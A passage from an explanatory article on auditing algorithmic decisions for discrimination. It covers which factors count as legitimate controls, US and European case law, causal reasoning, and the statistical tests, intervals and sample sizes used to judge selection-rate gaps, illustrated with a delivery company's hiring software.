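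If the women joined more recently, some of the difference in rank may be fair, and an auditor who ignores rank will blame the university for all of it. A better approach is to audit promotion too, as a separate decision. The same applies to any factor that the audited organisation produces itself, such as a manager's performance ratings. The delivery company's auditor can't do this so easily, because a different organisation issues the licences.

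A factor can be tainted by discrimination even if nobody was ever refused anything. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, workers' investments in their own skills may depend on the discrimination they expect. A woman who thinks delivery companies won't hire her has less reason to pay for driving lessons. She chooses not to learn, but her choice results from how she expects employers to behave.

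### When every input counts as legitimate

Corbett-Davies and colleagues define conditional statistical parity using a "limited set" of legitimate factors. The word "limited" is essential. Suppose a decision rule d uses only the factors in L. Everyone in a stratum has the same values of L, so the rule treats them all alike:

E[d(L) | L, A] = d(L) = E[d(L) | L]

Any rule that relies only on the characteristics an audit controls for will pass conditional statistical parity, however harsh the rule is. A lender could refuse everyone from the postcodes where most black residents live and still pass if the auditor accepted postcode as a legitimate factor.

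If L contains every input except race, the test only checks that the rule ignores race itself. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that conditional statistical parity is closely related to this idea of fairness through "blindness", and that it is difficult to find legitimate factors that are uncorrelated with race. If L also contains race, every rule passes, even one that detains every black defendant and releases every white one, because each stratum contains only one race.

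The Dutch student-grant system came close to this limit. Apart from an adjustment for some students, its risk score depended only on education, age and distance from the parents' home. Controlling for all three would therefore have removed any gap by construction, even though students with a non-European background were considerably more likely to be classed as high risk.

The same controls would have been useful for auditing the staff, who were more likely to pick students with a migration background even among those the algorithm had classed as low risk. Controlling for every official input is a good way to check whether people are following the official rule, though not to judge the rule itself.

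### Business necessity in American law

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, fewer black workers had the diploma that the company required for better jobs, just as fewer women at Berkeley applied to the departments that were easy to enter. Bickel and colleagues treated the choice of department as an explanation for the gap, while the Supreme Court saw the diploma requirement as the source of the discrimination.

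Unlike the delivery company, Duke Power chose its requirements, and it introduced them on the day Title VII took effect. The legal difference is that its requirements had little to do with the work. The business necessity test concerns whether the employer needs a factor, regardless of how people came to have it. The delivery company can't legally send unlicensed drivers onto the road, so it could justify requiring a licence for driving jobs even if the examiners were biased.

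How strict this test is depends on who applies it. In its June 2026 press release, the Justice Department says that employers need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps to serve a valid business purpose. It gives aptitude tests, criminal-background checks and SAT scores as examples. An auditor who adopted that standard could control for almost anything with some connection to performance.

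The underlying opinion goes further, allowing disparate impact only as evidence of intentional discrimination, according to HR Law Watch's *Disparate impact theory faces further federal scrutiny* (2026). The licence preference would then matter only if the company had adopted it to keep women out.

The statute is stricter than this, and the law firm Ogletree stresses that an agency cannot repeal it. An auditor who wants a test that will outlast one administration should therefore use the statutory wording, "job-related and consistent with business necessity".

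Courts also have to choose between rival lists of controls. In a lawsuit over Harvard's undergraduate admissions, the plaintiffs' economist, Peter Arcidiacono, calculated that an Asian-American man with a 25% chance of admission would have a 36% chance if only his race were changed to white. Harvard's economist, David Card, used a different list of controls that included interview performance, and the disparity disappeared.

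Card's list contained a biased factor if interviewers had marked Asian-American applicants down because of their race, but Arcidiacono's list omitted a legitimate factor if the interviews measured something relevant. More sophisticated statistics couldn't have settled this without evidence about the interviews.

### Justification and comparison groups in European law

*Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* focuses on the United Kingdom, whose discrimination law is broadly the same as the European Union's. It explains that some factors, such as a state retirement age that differs between men and women, can never serve as an excuse because they correspond exactly to a protected characteristic. British courts treat a rule based on such a factor as direct discrimination, which generally cannot be justified, whatever the motive.

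The preference for licence holders would fall under indirect discrimination because driving licences are not an exact stand-in for sex. A woman would have to show that it put women at a particular disadvantage compared with men, but she would not have to prove why fewer women had licences. The company could then argue that the preference was proportionate, and a court would weigh the company's need for it against the harm.

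The choice of comparison group can decide the first stage. Women are clearly at a disadvantage among all applicants but not among licence holders, and the second comparison leaves out everyone the preference harms. It makes more sense to start with all applicants and consider the licence when the company tries to justify its preference. Statistical parity then shows whether the company has something to justify, and conditional statistical parity shows how much of the gap the licence accounts for if the justification succeeds.

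A Finnish tribunal examined a bank's credit-scoring model factor by factor. The bank had refused a man credit for online purchases without asking about his income. Its model awarded points according to how common bad credit records were among people like him.

| Factor | The tribunal's view |
|---|---|
| Income, debts, assets, employment | The bank should have considered these |
| Place of residence | No evidence that it showed an individual's ability to repay |
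| First language | Divided people along ethnic lines without an acceptable reason |
| Age | Not acceptable here, but might be for young people with little credit history |
| Gender | Prohibited by law |

The man would have got the credit if he had been a woman. The tribunal ordered the bank to stop the practice and backed the order with a conditional fine.

A factor is not legitimate just because it is predictive. Since a European Court of Justice ruling, for example, insurers may not use sex to set individual premiums, even where it predicts risk.

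### Legitimacy as part of the true process

*Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* also turns this reasoning into a definition. A feature is non-legitimate if a perfect model of how an outcome such as default comes about would not use it. Hair length may help a lender's software because it is correlated with sex, but it doesn't affect whether someone repays a loan. A postcode is legitimate for flood insurance, since it gives information about the land, but probably not for university admission.

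Under this definition, if biased examiners refused licences to good drivers, the delivery company's licence column is not legitimate as evidence of skill, because the perfect model would use driving skill itself. The column is still legitimate as a legal requirement for driving jobs, since nobody can legally do them without a licence.

The drawback, which the paper acknowledges, is that nobody ever observes the perfect model. This also limits the paper's proposed criterion, conditional estimation parity, which compares groups' estimation errors instead of their decisions:

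E[ε | A, L] = E[ε | L], where ε = estimated chance − true chance

Suppose the delivery company's software gives male licence holders an average 70% chance of doing the job well and female licence holders 60%. The whole gap is error if the true figures are both 65%, but none of it is if they are 70% and 60%. In the Finnish case, the model ranked Finnish speakers below Swedish speakers even after controlling for legitimate factors. The tribunal had concluded that there should be no legitimate difference in creditworthiness between the two groups, so the paper could attribute the gap to error. An auditor who sees only the decisions would have to make a similar assumption. When the true chances are equal, the criterion reduces to conditional statistical parity.

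### Causal routes and their limits

Causal models describe the dispute as one about routes. Sex may affect selection directly, if the software or a recruiter responds to it, and indirectly, by affecting who holds a licence:

sex → selection

sex → licence → selection

Statistical parity counts both the direct effect of group membership on the decision and its indirect effect through the licence. Controlling for the licence is meant to leave only the direct effect. A causal model makes this choice explicit, but somebody still has to decide whether the indirect effect is acceptable.

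Controlling for the licence can also create a false direct effect. Suppose rural applicants of both sexes are more likely to hold a licence, and the company prefers rural applicants. If women in cities rarely get a licence, women with one will be disproportionately rural. Among licence holders, the company will then seem to favour women for their sex when the real reason is where they live.

Some lawyers and statisticians define discrimination as the direct effect. In his book *Causality*, Judea Pearl cites *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, in which an appeals court considered whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race had been different and everything else the same. Phenomenal World (2019) notes that this interpretation is disputed in law. *Griggs* is a good reason to doubt it, because Duke Power's requirements would have been unlawful even if the company had treated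 black and white workers with the same diploma and test results identically.

*Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) describes a deeper objection from the philosopher Lily Hu. It concerns a well-known experiment in which researchers sent employers fake résumés that were identical except for names that implied different races. Hu argues that it is incoherent to imagine changing someone's race while leaving all their other attributes unchanged, because race affects so many of them.

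The experiment can still show that employers respond differently to the same résumé under a different name. But the objection is serious for an auditor who controls for everything on the résumé and concludes that race made no difference, because the applicant's school, address and first job may all have depended on race.

### Evidence about a factor and judgements of value

Much of the disagreement over the licence is about facts that somebody could collect:

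| Issue | Possible evidence | Result that would count against controlling for the licence |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The duties of each job, and how well unlicensed staff perform them | Depot staff do equally well without one |
| Fair access | A new driving test, with different examiners, for a random sample of people who had failed | Far more of the women pass than of the men |
| The company's own influence | Its past adverts, training offers and treatment of female drivers | It paid for men's driving lessons but not women's |
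| Alternatives | A trial of the company's own skills test | The test predicts performance equally well with a smaller gap |

Some of this evidence requires outcome data, but only for a sample of staff rather than all 1,000 applicants. None of it requires the auditor to see how the software works.

Evidence can't determine who should bear the burden of an injustice. Suppose the new driving tests prove that the examiners were biased. One person might say that the company treated every licence holder alike and isn't responsible for the examiners. Another might say that the company benefits from a system that excludes women, and should at least pay for the women it rejected to retake the test. They can agree on every fact in the table and still disagree about whether the gap in driving jobs counts against the company.

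Proportionality also requires a value judgement. If the company's own skills test halved the gap but cost £200 per applicant, no study could show whether that was too much to expect the company to pay. The depot jobs are easier to judge, because if the work there doesn't involve driving, the auditor has no reason to control for the licence, whether or not the examiners were fair.

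## How large a gap counts as evidence

Even when an auditor has decided whom to compare and which factors to control for, the selection rates will almost never be exactly equal. The auditor might set a limit on their ratio, set a limit on the difference in percentage points, or run a significance test. These methods can disagree:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | Difference | p-value |
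|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 70% | 15 points | 0.34 |
| Large employer | 5,200 of 10,000 | 5,000 of 10,000 | 96% | 2 points | 0.005 |
| Delivery company | 260 of 500 | 160 of 500 | 62% | 20 points | Below 0.001 |

A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if both groups had the same chance of selection. Researchers conventionally call a gap statistically significant when p is below 0.05. The small employer fails the four-fifths rule, but equal chances would produce a gap at least as large as its own about a third of the time. The large employer passes comfortably, although equal chances would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 times.

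These p-values come from a two-proportion test, which divides the gap by its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and s is the overall selection rate. If z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, p is below 0.05. For the delivery company, z is 6.4.

Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, describe two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, one with 100 applicants of each sex and the other with 10. At both firms, the hiring rate for women is 67% of the rate for men, but if the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed the four-fifths rule in the other direction. The gap at the larger firm is better evidence, as they point out, though even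 there the p-value is about 0.10. They report that American courts have generally relied on significance tests rather than the four-fifths rule, and that some courts also consider whether a gap is large enough to matter in practice.

Courts have good reason to consider both, because almost any gap becomes statistically significant with enough applicants. If the large employer had a million applicants of each sex, a gap of 0.2 points would give the same p-value as its 2-point gap does now.

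The auditor has records of all 1,000 of the delivery company's applicants, so the 20-point gap among them is exact. But the software might not produce a similar gap with other applicants from the same source. That uncertainty matters if the company intends to keep using it.

### Intervals and the burden of proof

A confidence interval shows the size of a gap and its uncertainty together. For a ratio, the usual method is to calculate the interval on a logarithmic scale:

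ln(s₁/s₂) ± 1.96 × √[(1 − s₁)/x₁ + (1 − s₂)/x₂]

x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of people selected. For the delivery company, with women as group 1, this is −0.486 ± 0.153, or −0.639 to −0.332. Converting back from logarithms gives a 95% interval for the ratio of about 0.53 to 0.72. The whole interval is below 0.8, so luck is a poor explanation for the company's failure. The interval for the difference is 14 to 26 points.

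*A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2020) builds its interval on the ratio itself, without logarithms. This makes little difference for the delivery company, whose interval becomes 0.52 to 0.71. For a firm that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, the method gives −0.37 to 1.71, although a ratio of hiring rates can't be negative. The logarithmic version gives 0.14 to 3.17, which includes only possible values but is so wide that we can conclude little from the firm's figures.

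Besse and colleagues also compared German credit decisions by applicants' origin and calculated a ratio of 0.77, with an interval of 0.68 to 0.87. Because the interval includes 0.8, they conclude that the data cannot show discrimination. This presumes that the bank does not discriminate unless the data show otherwise. The formal test in their appendix starts from the opposite presumption, that the ratio is no higher than the threshold, and the bank would not pass it. The interval also excludes 1, so there was probably some gap.

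The German result is better described as inconclusive than as a pass or a fail. An auditor who has to give a verdict should decide beforehand which side bears the burden of proof. An auditor can show that a gap is acceptably small only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance. A high p-value isn't enough, because a small sample can produce one whether or not the system is fair.

### Exact tests for small groups

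The two-proportion test relies on an approximation that works poorly for small groups, which Fisher's exact test avoids. For the small employer, Fisher's test takes as given that there were 20 men, 20 women and 17 places, and considers every way of choosing 17 people from the 40. If sex made no difference, all of these would be equally likely. In 52% of them, the split between men and women is at least as uneven as 10 to 7, so p is 0.52, compared with 0.34 from the two-proportion test.

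The choice of test can change whether a gap is statistically significant. Suppose an employer selects 7 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. The two-proportion test gives p = 0.025, which is significant by the usual standard, but Fisher's test gives 0.07, which is not. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, note that when valid tests conflict like this, a court has to decide on the facts of the case. Fisher's test is safer for such small numbers, but it tends to be cautious and can miss real gaps.

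Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, propose a large-sample test when all four counts (selected and rejected, inside and outside the group) are at least 30, and a Bayesian method otherwise. The Bayesian method starts by treating all possible rates as equally plausible, updates this with the observed counts, and draws many plausible pairs of rates. The middle 95% of the gaps between the paired rates form the interval. For the small employer, it would run from roughly 15 points in women's favour to 40 points in men's.

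A group can be too small for any result to count as evidence. If a system rejects half of everyone, a group of 10 needs at least 9 rejections to show a disadvantage. If the system rejects 90% of everyone, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, because 35 rejections in a row would happen about 2.5% of the time even if the group faced the same 90% chance of rejection as everyone else.

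Ferrara and colleagues present their test as a replacement for arbitrary thresholds, but the 5% significance level is also a convention. They count any statistically significant gap as a violation, which would include the large employer's 2-point gap. They also treat the four-fifths rule as a 20-point limit on the difference between selection rates, but the rule requires a ratio of at least 80%. An employer that selected 25% of men and 10% of women would meet the 20-point limit with a ratio of only 40%.

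### Combining several strata

An auditor who accepts the driving licence as a legitimate factor has a gap to test in each stratum. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test combines them. In each stratum, it compares the number of men selected with the number expected if the places had gone to men and women in proportion to their numbers there. For a stratum with n people, of whom m are men, w are women, x were selected and r were rejected:

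expected men selected = m × x / n

variance = m × w × x × r / [n²(n − 1)]

The auditor adds up the differences between actual and expected numbers, squares the total, and divides by the sum of the variances. A result above 3.84 means p is below 0.05. At the delivery company, the expected numbers are 240 men with a licence and 20 without. The company selected exactly those numbers, so the result is zero.

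The test is most useful when there are many small strata. A single depot that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women provides almost no evidence, but if twenty depots do this, the combined p-value is about 0.02. By the same logic, under the Uniform Guidelines, the EEOC and other agencies may consider results from a longer period, or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere, when numbers are too small to be reliable.

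Like other summaries of many strata, the test can miss gaps that run in opposite directions. In the earlier variant where the software selects 70% of women and 60% of men with a licence, and 10% of women and 20% of men without one, the gap is significant in each stratum (p is about 0.03 and 0.007), but the combined p-value is 0.59. The combined p-value for Berkeley's six departments is about 0.2, despite strong evidence of a gap in women's favour in department A.

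### Many groups and overlapping groups

The more groups an auditor compares, the more likely it is that one of them fails the four-fifths rule by chance alone. Suppose an employer selects people by lottery, giving everyone a 40% chance. With two groups of 50 people, the lower selection rate will be less than 80% of the higher one roughly a third of the time. With ten groups of 50, the highest rate will typically be about 51% and the lowest about 29%, a ratio of 58%.

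A tiny group can also have the highest selection rate, which every other group is then compared with. If four non-binary people had applied to the delivery company and the software had selected three of them, their rate would be the highest, at 75%. Men's ratio would then be 69%, so men would fail the rule too. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) lets auditors leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data. According to the National Law Review, the published summary must still give the reason, the number of applicants in that category and their selection or scoring rate. A minimum number of people would be more sensible than a percentage, since 2% of 1,000 applicants is 20 people, but 2% of 500,000 is 10,000.

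Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* warns that significance tests on many groups also create false alarms. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests of a fair system at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. The Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.05/20, or 0.0025, so the large employer's 0.005 would no longer be significant. When groups overlap, as women and women over 50 do, their results tend to be correlated, which makes this correction stricter than necessary.

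*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) develops tests and bounds for large collections of subgroups. One of its audits tests whether each subgroup's disparity exceeds 0.05, rather than whether it differs from zero, so a trivial gap in a large subgroup doesn't count as a violation.

Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by the group's share of the population, so a 50-point gap affecting 1% of people counts the same as a 1-point gap affecting half of them. This prevents tiny groups from dominating an audit, but it could also hide severe treatment of a small minority. Reporting that group's gap with its wide uncertainty interval and collecting more data would be better.

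### How many cases an audit needs

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, stress that auditors should plan for enough data to have a high probability of detecting unfairness if it exists. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% level, a standard formula gives the number needed in each of two equal groups:

n = 7.85 × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)²

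To detect a gap between selection rates of 50% and 40%, an auditor needs about 385 people in each group. For 50% and 45%, the number is about 1,560, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the required sample. Unequal group sizes make a sample less informative, so 900 men and 100 women are only about as informative as 180 men and 180 women.

If each case is expensive, the auditor may want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But repeatedly checking an ordinary p-value increases the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who tests a fair system at ten equally spaced points and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will raise a false alarm about 19% of the time.

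*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) uses a test designed for repeated checking. After each case, the test compares how well the data fit a gap above 5 points with how well they fit a gap of 5 points or less. The audit stops when the log of this likelihood ratio reaches 2.77, which indicates a violation, or −1.56, which indicates compliance. If the log ratio reaches neither threshold after 4,000 cases, or the cases run out first, the result is inconclusive.

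They tried this on models that predict whether people earn more than $50,000, using Californian data from the American Community Survey (ACS) and the Adult data. In some audits they saw only decisions. In others they saw scores between 0 and 1, or logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into scores. These are the average numbers of cases over 20 runs:

| Data and model | Actual gap in selection rates | Decisions only | Scores | Logits |
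|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS, fully trained | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| ACS, briefly trained | 8.9 points | 2,412 | 2,406 | 691 |
| Adult, fully trained | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| Adult, briefly trained | 17.1 points | 215 | 114 | 75 |

The size of the gap mattered more than access to scores. On the ACS data, 25% to 30% of the decision-only audits were inconclusive, even though the gaps were nearly twice the tolerance. The advantage of using logits doesn't come from a fair comparison, because those audits test the difference in average logits, with a separate tolerance, rather than the difference in selection rates. Pitsiorlas and colleagues don't guarantee the error rates of any of these tests, and they treat the stopping points as practical settings.

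They also tested equal opportunity, which required outcome labels because they sampled only people who actually earned more than $50,000. On the Adult data, the gaps in true positive rates were 7.5 and 8.2 percentage points, and 70% to 80% of the decision-only audits were inconclusive. Using all 3,362 eligible people gave the right answer every time, but only because they had calculated the "actual" gap from the same people.

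A model trained on the Adult data to satisfy statistical parity had a gap of only 0.4 percentage points in selection rates, but 32 points in true positive rates.

### When the model changes

An audit describes the software that the auditor tested, which the company may replace the following week. An earlier proposal would make any new model repeat the old one's decisions on the audited cases. Ajarra and Basu (2026) say in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* that this leaves the company with essentially the same model. They suggest that the company instead tell the auditor what kinds of model it might adopt. The auditor then uses the current model's decisions, without outcome labels, to look for models of those kinds with the same gap in selection rates.

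If there are N candidates, and the auditor wants an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of decisions needed is at most of the order of

(18/ε²) × ln(8N/δ)

If the constants are taken literally, a 5-point error at 95% confidence would require about 86,000 decisions for 1,000 candidates and about 136,000 for a million, so the number of decisions depends much more on the precision required than on the number of candidates. These are worst-case figures. In experiments with 1,000 decisions, the error in estimating the gap was 2.3 points on the COMPAS data and 0.8 points on records of student performance.

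For an infinite set of candidate models, the number of decisions needed depends on what Ajarra and Basu call the SP dimension, which measures how many different patterns of treatment between groups the models can produce. The SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, the standard measure of how flexible a set of models is. If the VC dimension is infinite, no finite number of decisions is enough.

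Preserving a gap doesn't make it acceptable. If the delivery company used this method, the auditor would find it replacement models that also select women at a rate 20 percentage points lower than men. Once the company has chosen a new model, a simpler check is to run it on the same 1,000 applicants and recalculate the rates. This requires access to the new model, but no theory about the models the company might have chosen.

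### What an audit report should state

A reader can recalculate most of the figures in a decision-only audit if the report gives the number of people selected and the total in every group and stratum. The report should also state:

- which version of the software the auditor tested, on which applicants and over what period
- the threshold, comparison group and legitimate factors, and whether the auditor chose them before seeing the results
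- every comparison the auditor made, including those that found nothing, and any correction for multiple tests
- how many people belonged to unknown or excluded groups, which New York City's rules also require
- the test and the method for calculating intervals, and the stopping rule if the audit was sequential
- the smallest gap that the audit had a good chance of detecting.

The full list of comparisons is important because an auditor can otherwise choose the most flattering measure, as Ferrara and colleagues warn.

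For the delivery company, the main table would look like this:

| Applicants | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio, women to men | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 260 of 500 | 160 of 500 | 0.62 | 0.53 to 0.72 |
| With a licence | 240 of 400 | 90 of 150 | 1.00 | 0.86 to 1.17 |
| Without a licence | 20 of 100 | 70 of 350 | 1.00 | 0.64 to 1.56 |

Among licence holders, the data are good evidence that the software would meet the four-fifths rule with similar applicants. The company's defence is weaker for people without a licence, because the software selected only 20 men in that group and the interval extends well below 0.8. The auditor would need more applicants without a licence before concluding that the software treats men and women in the group alike.
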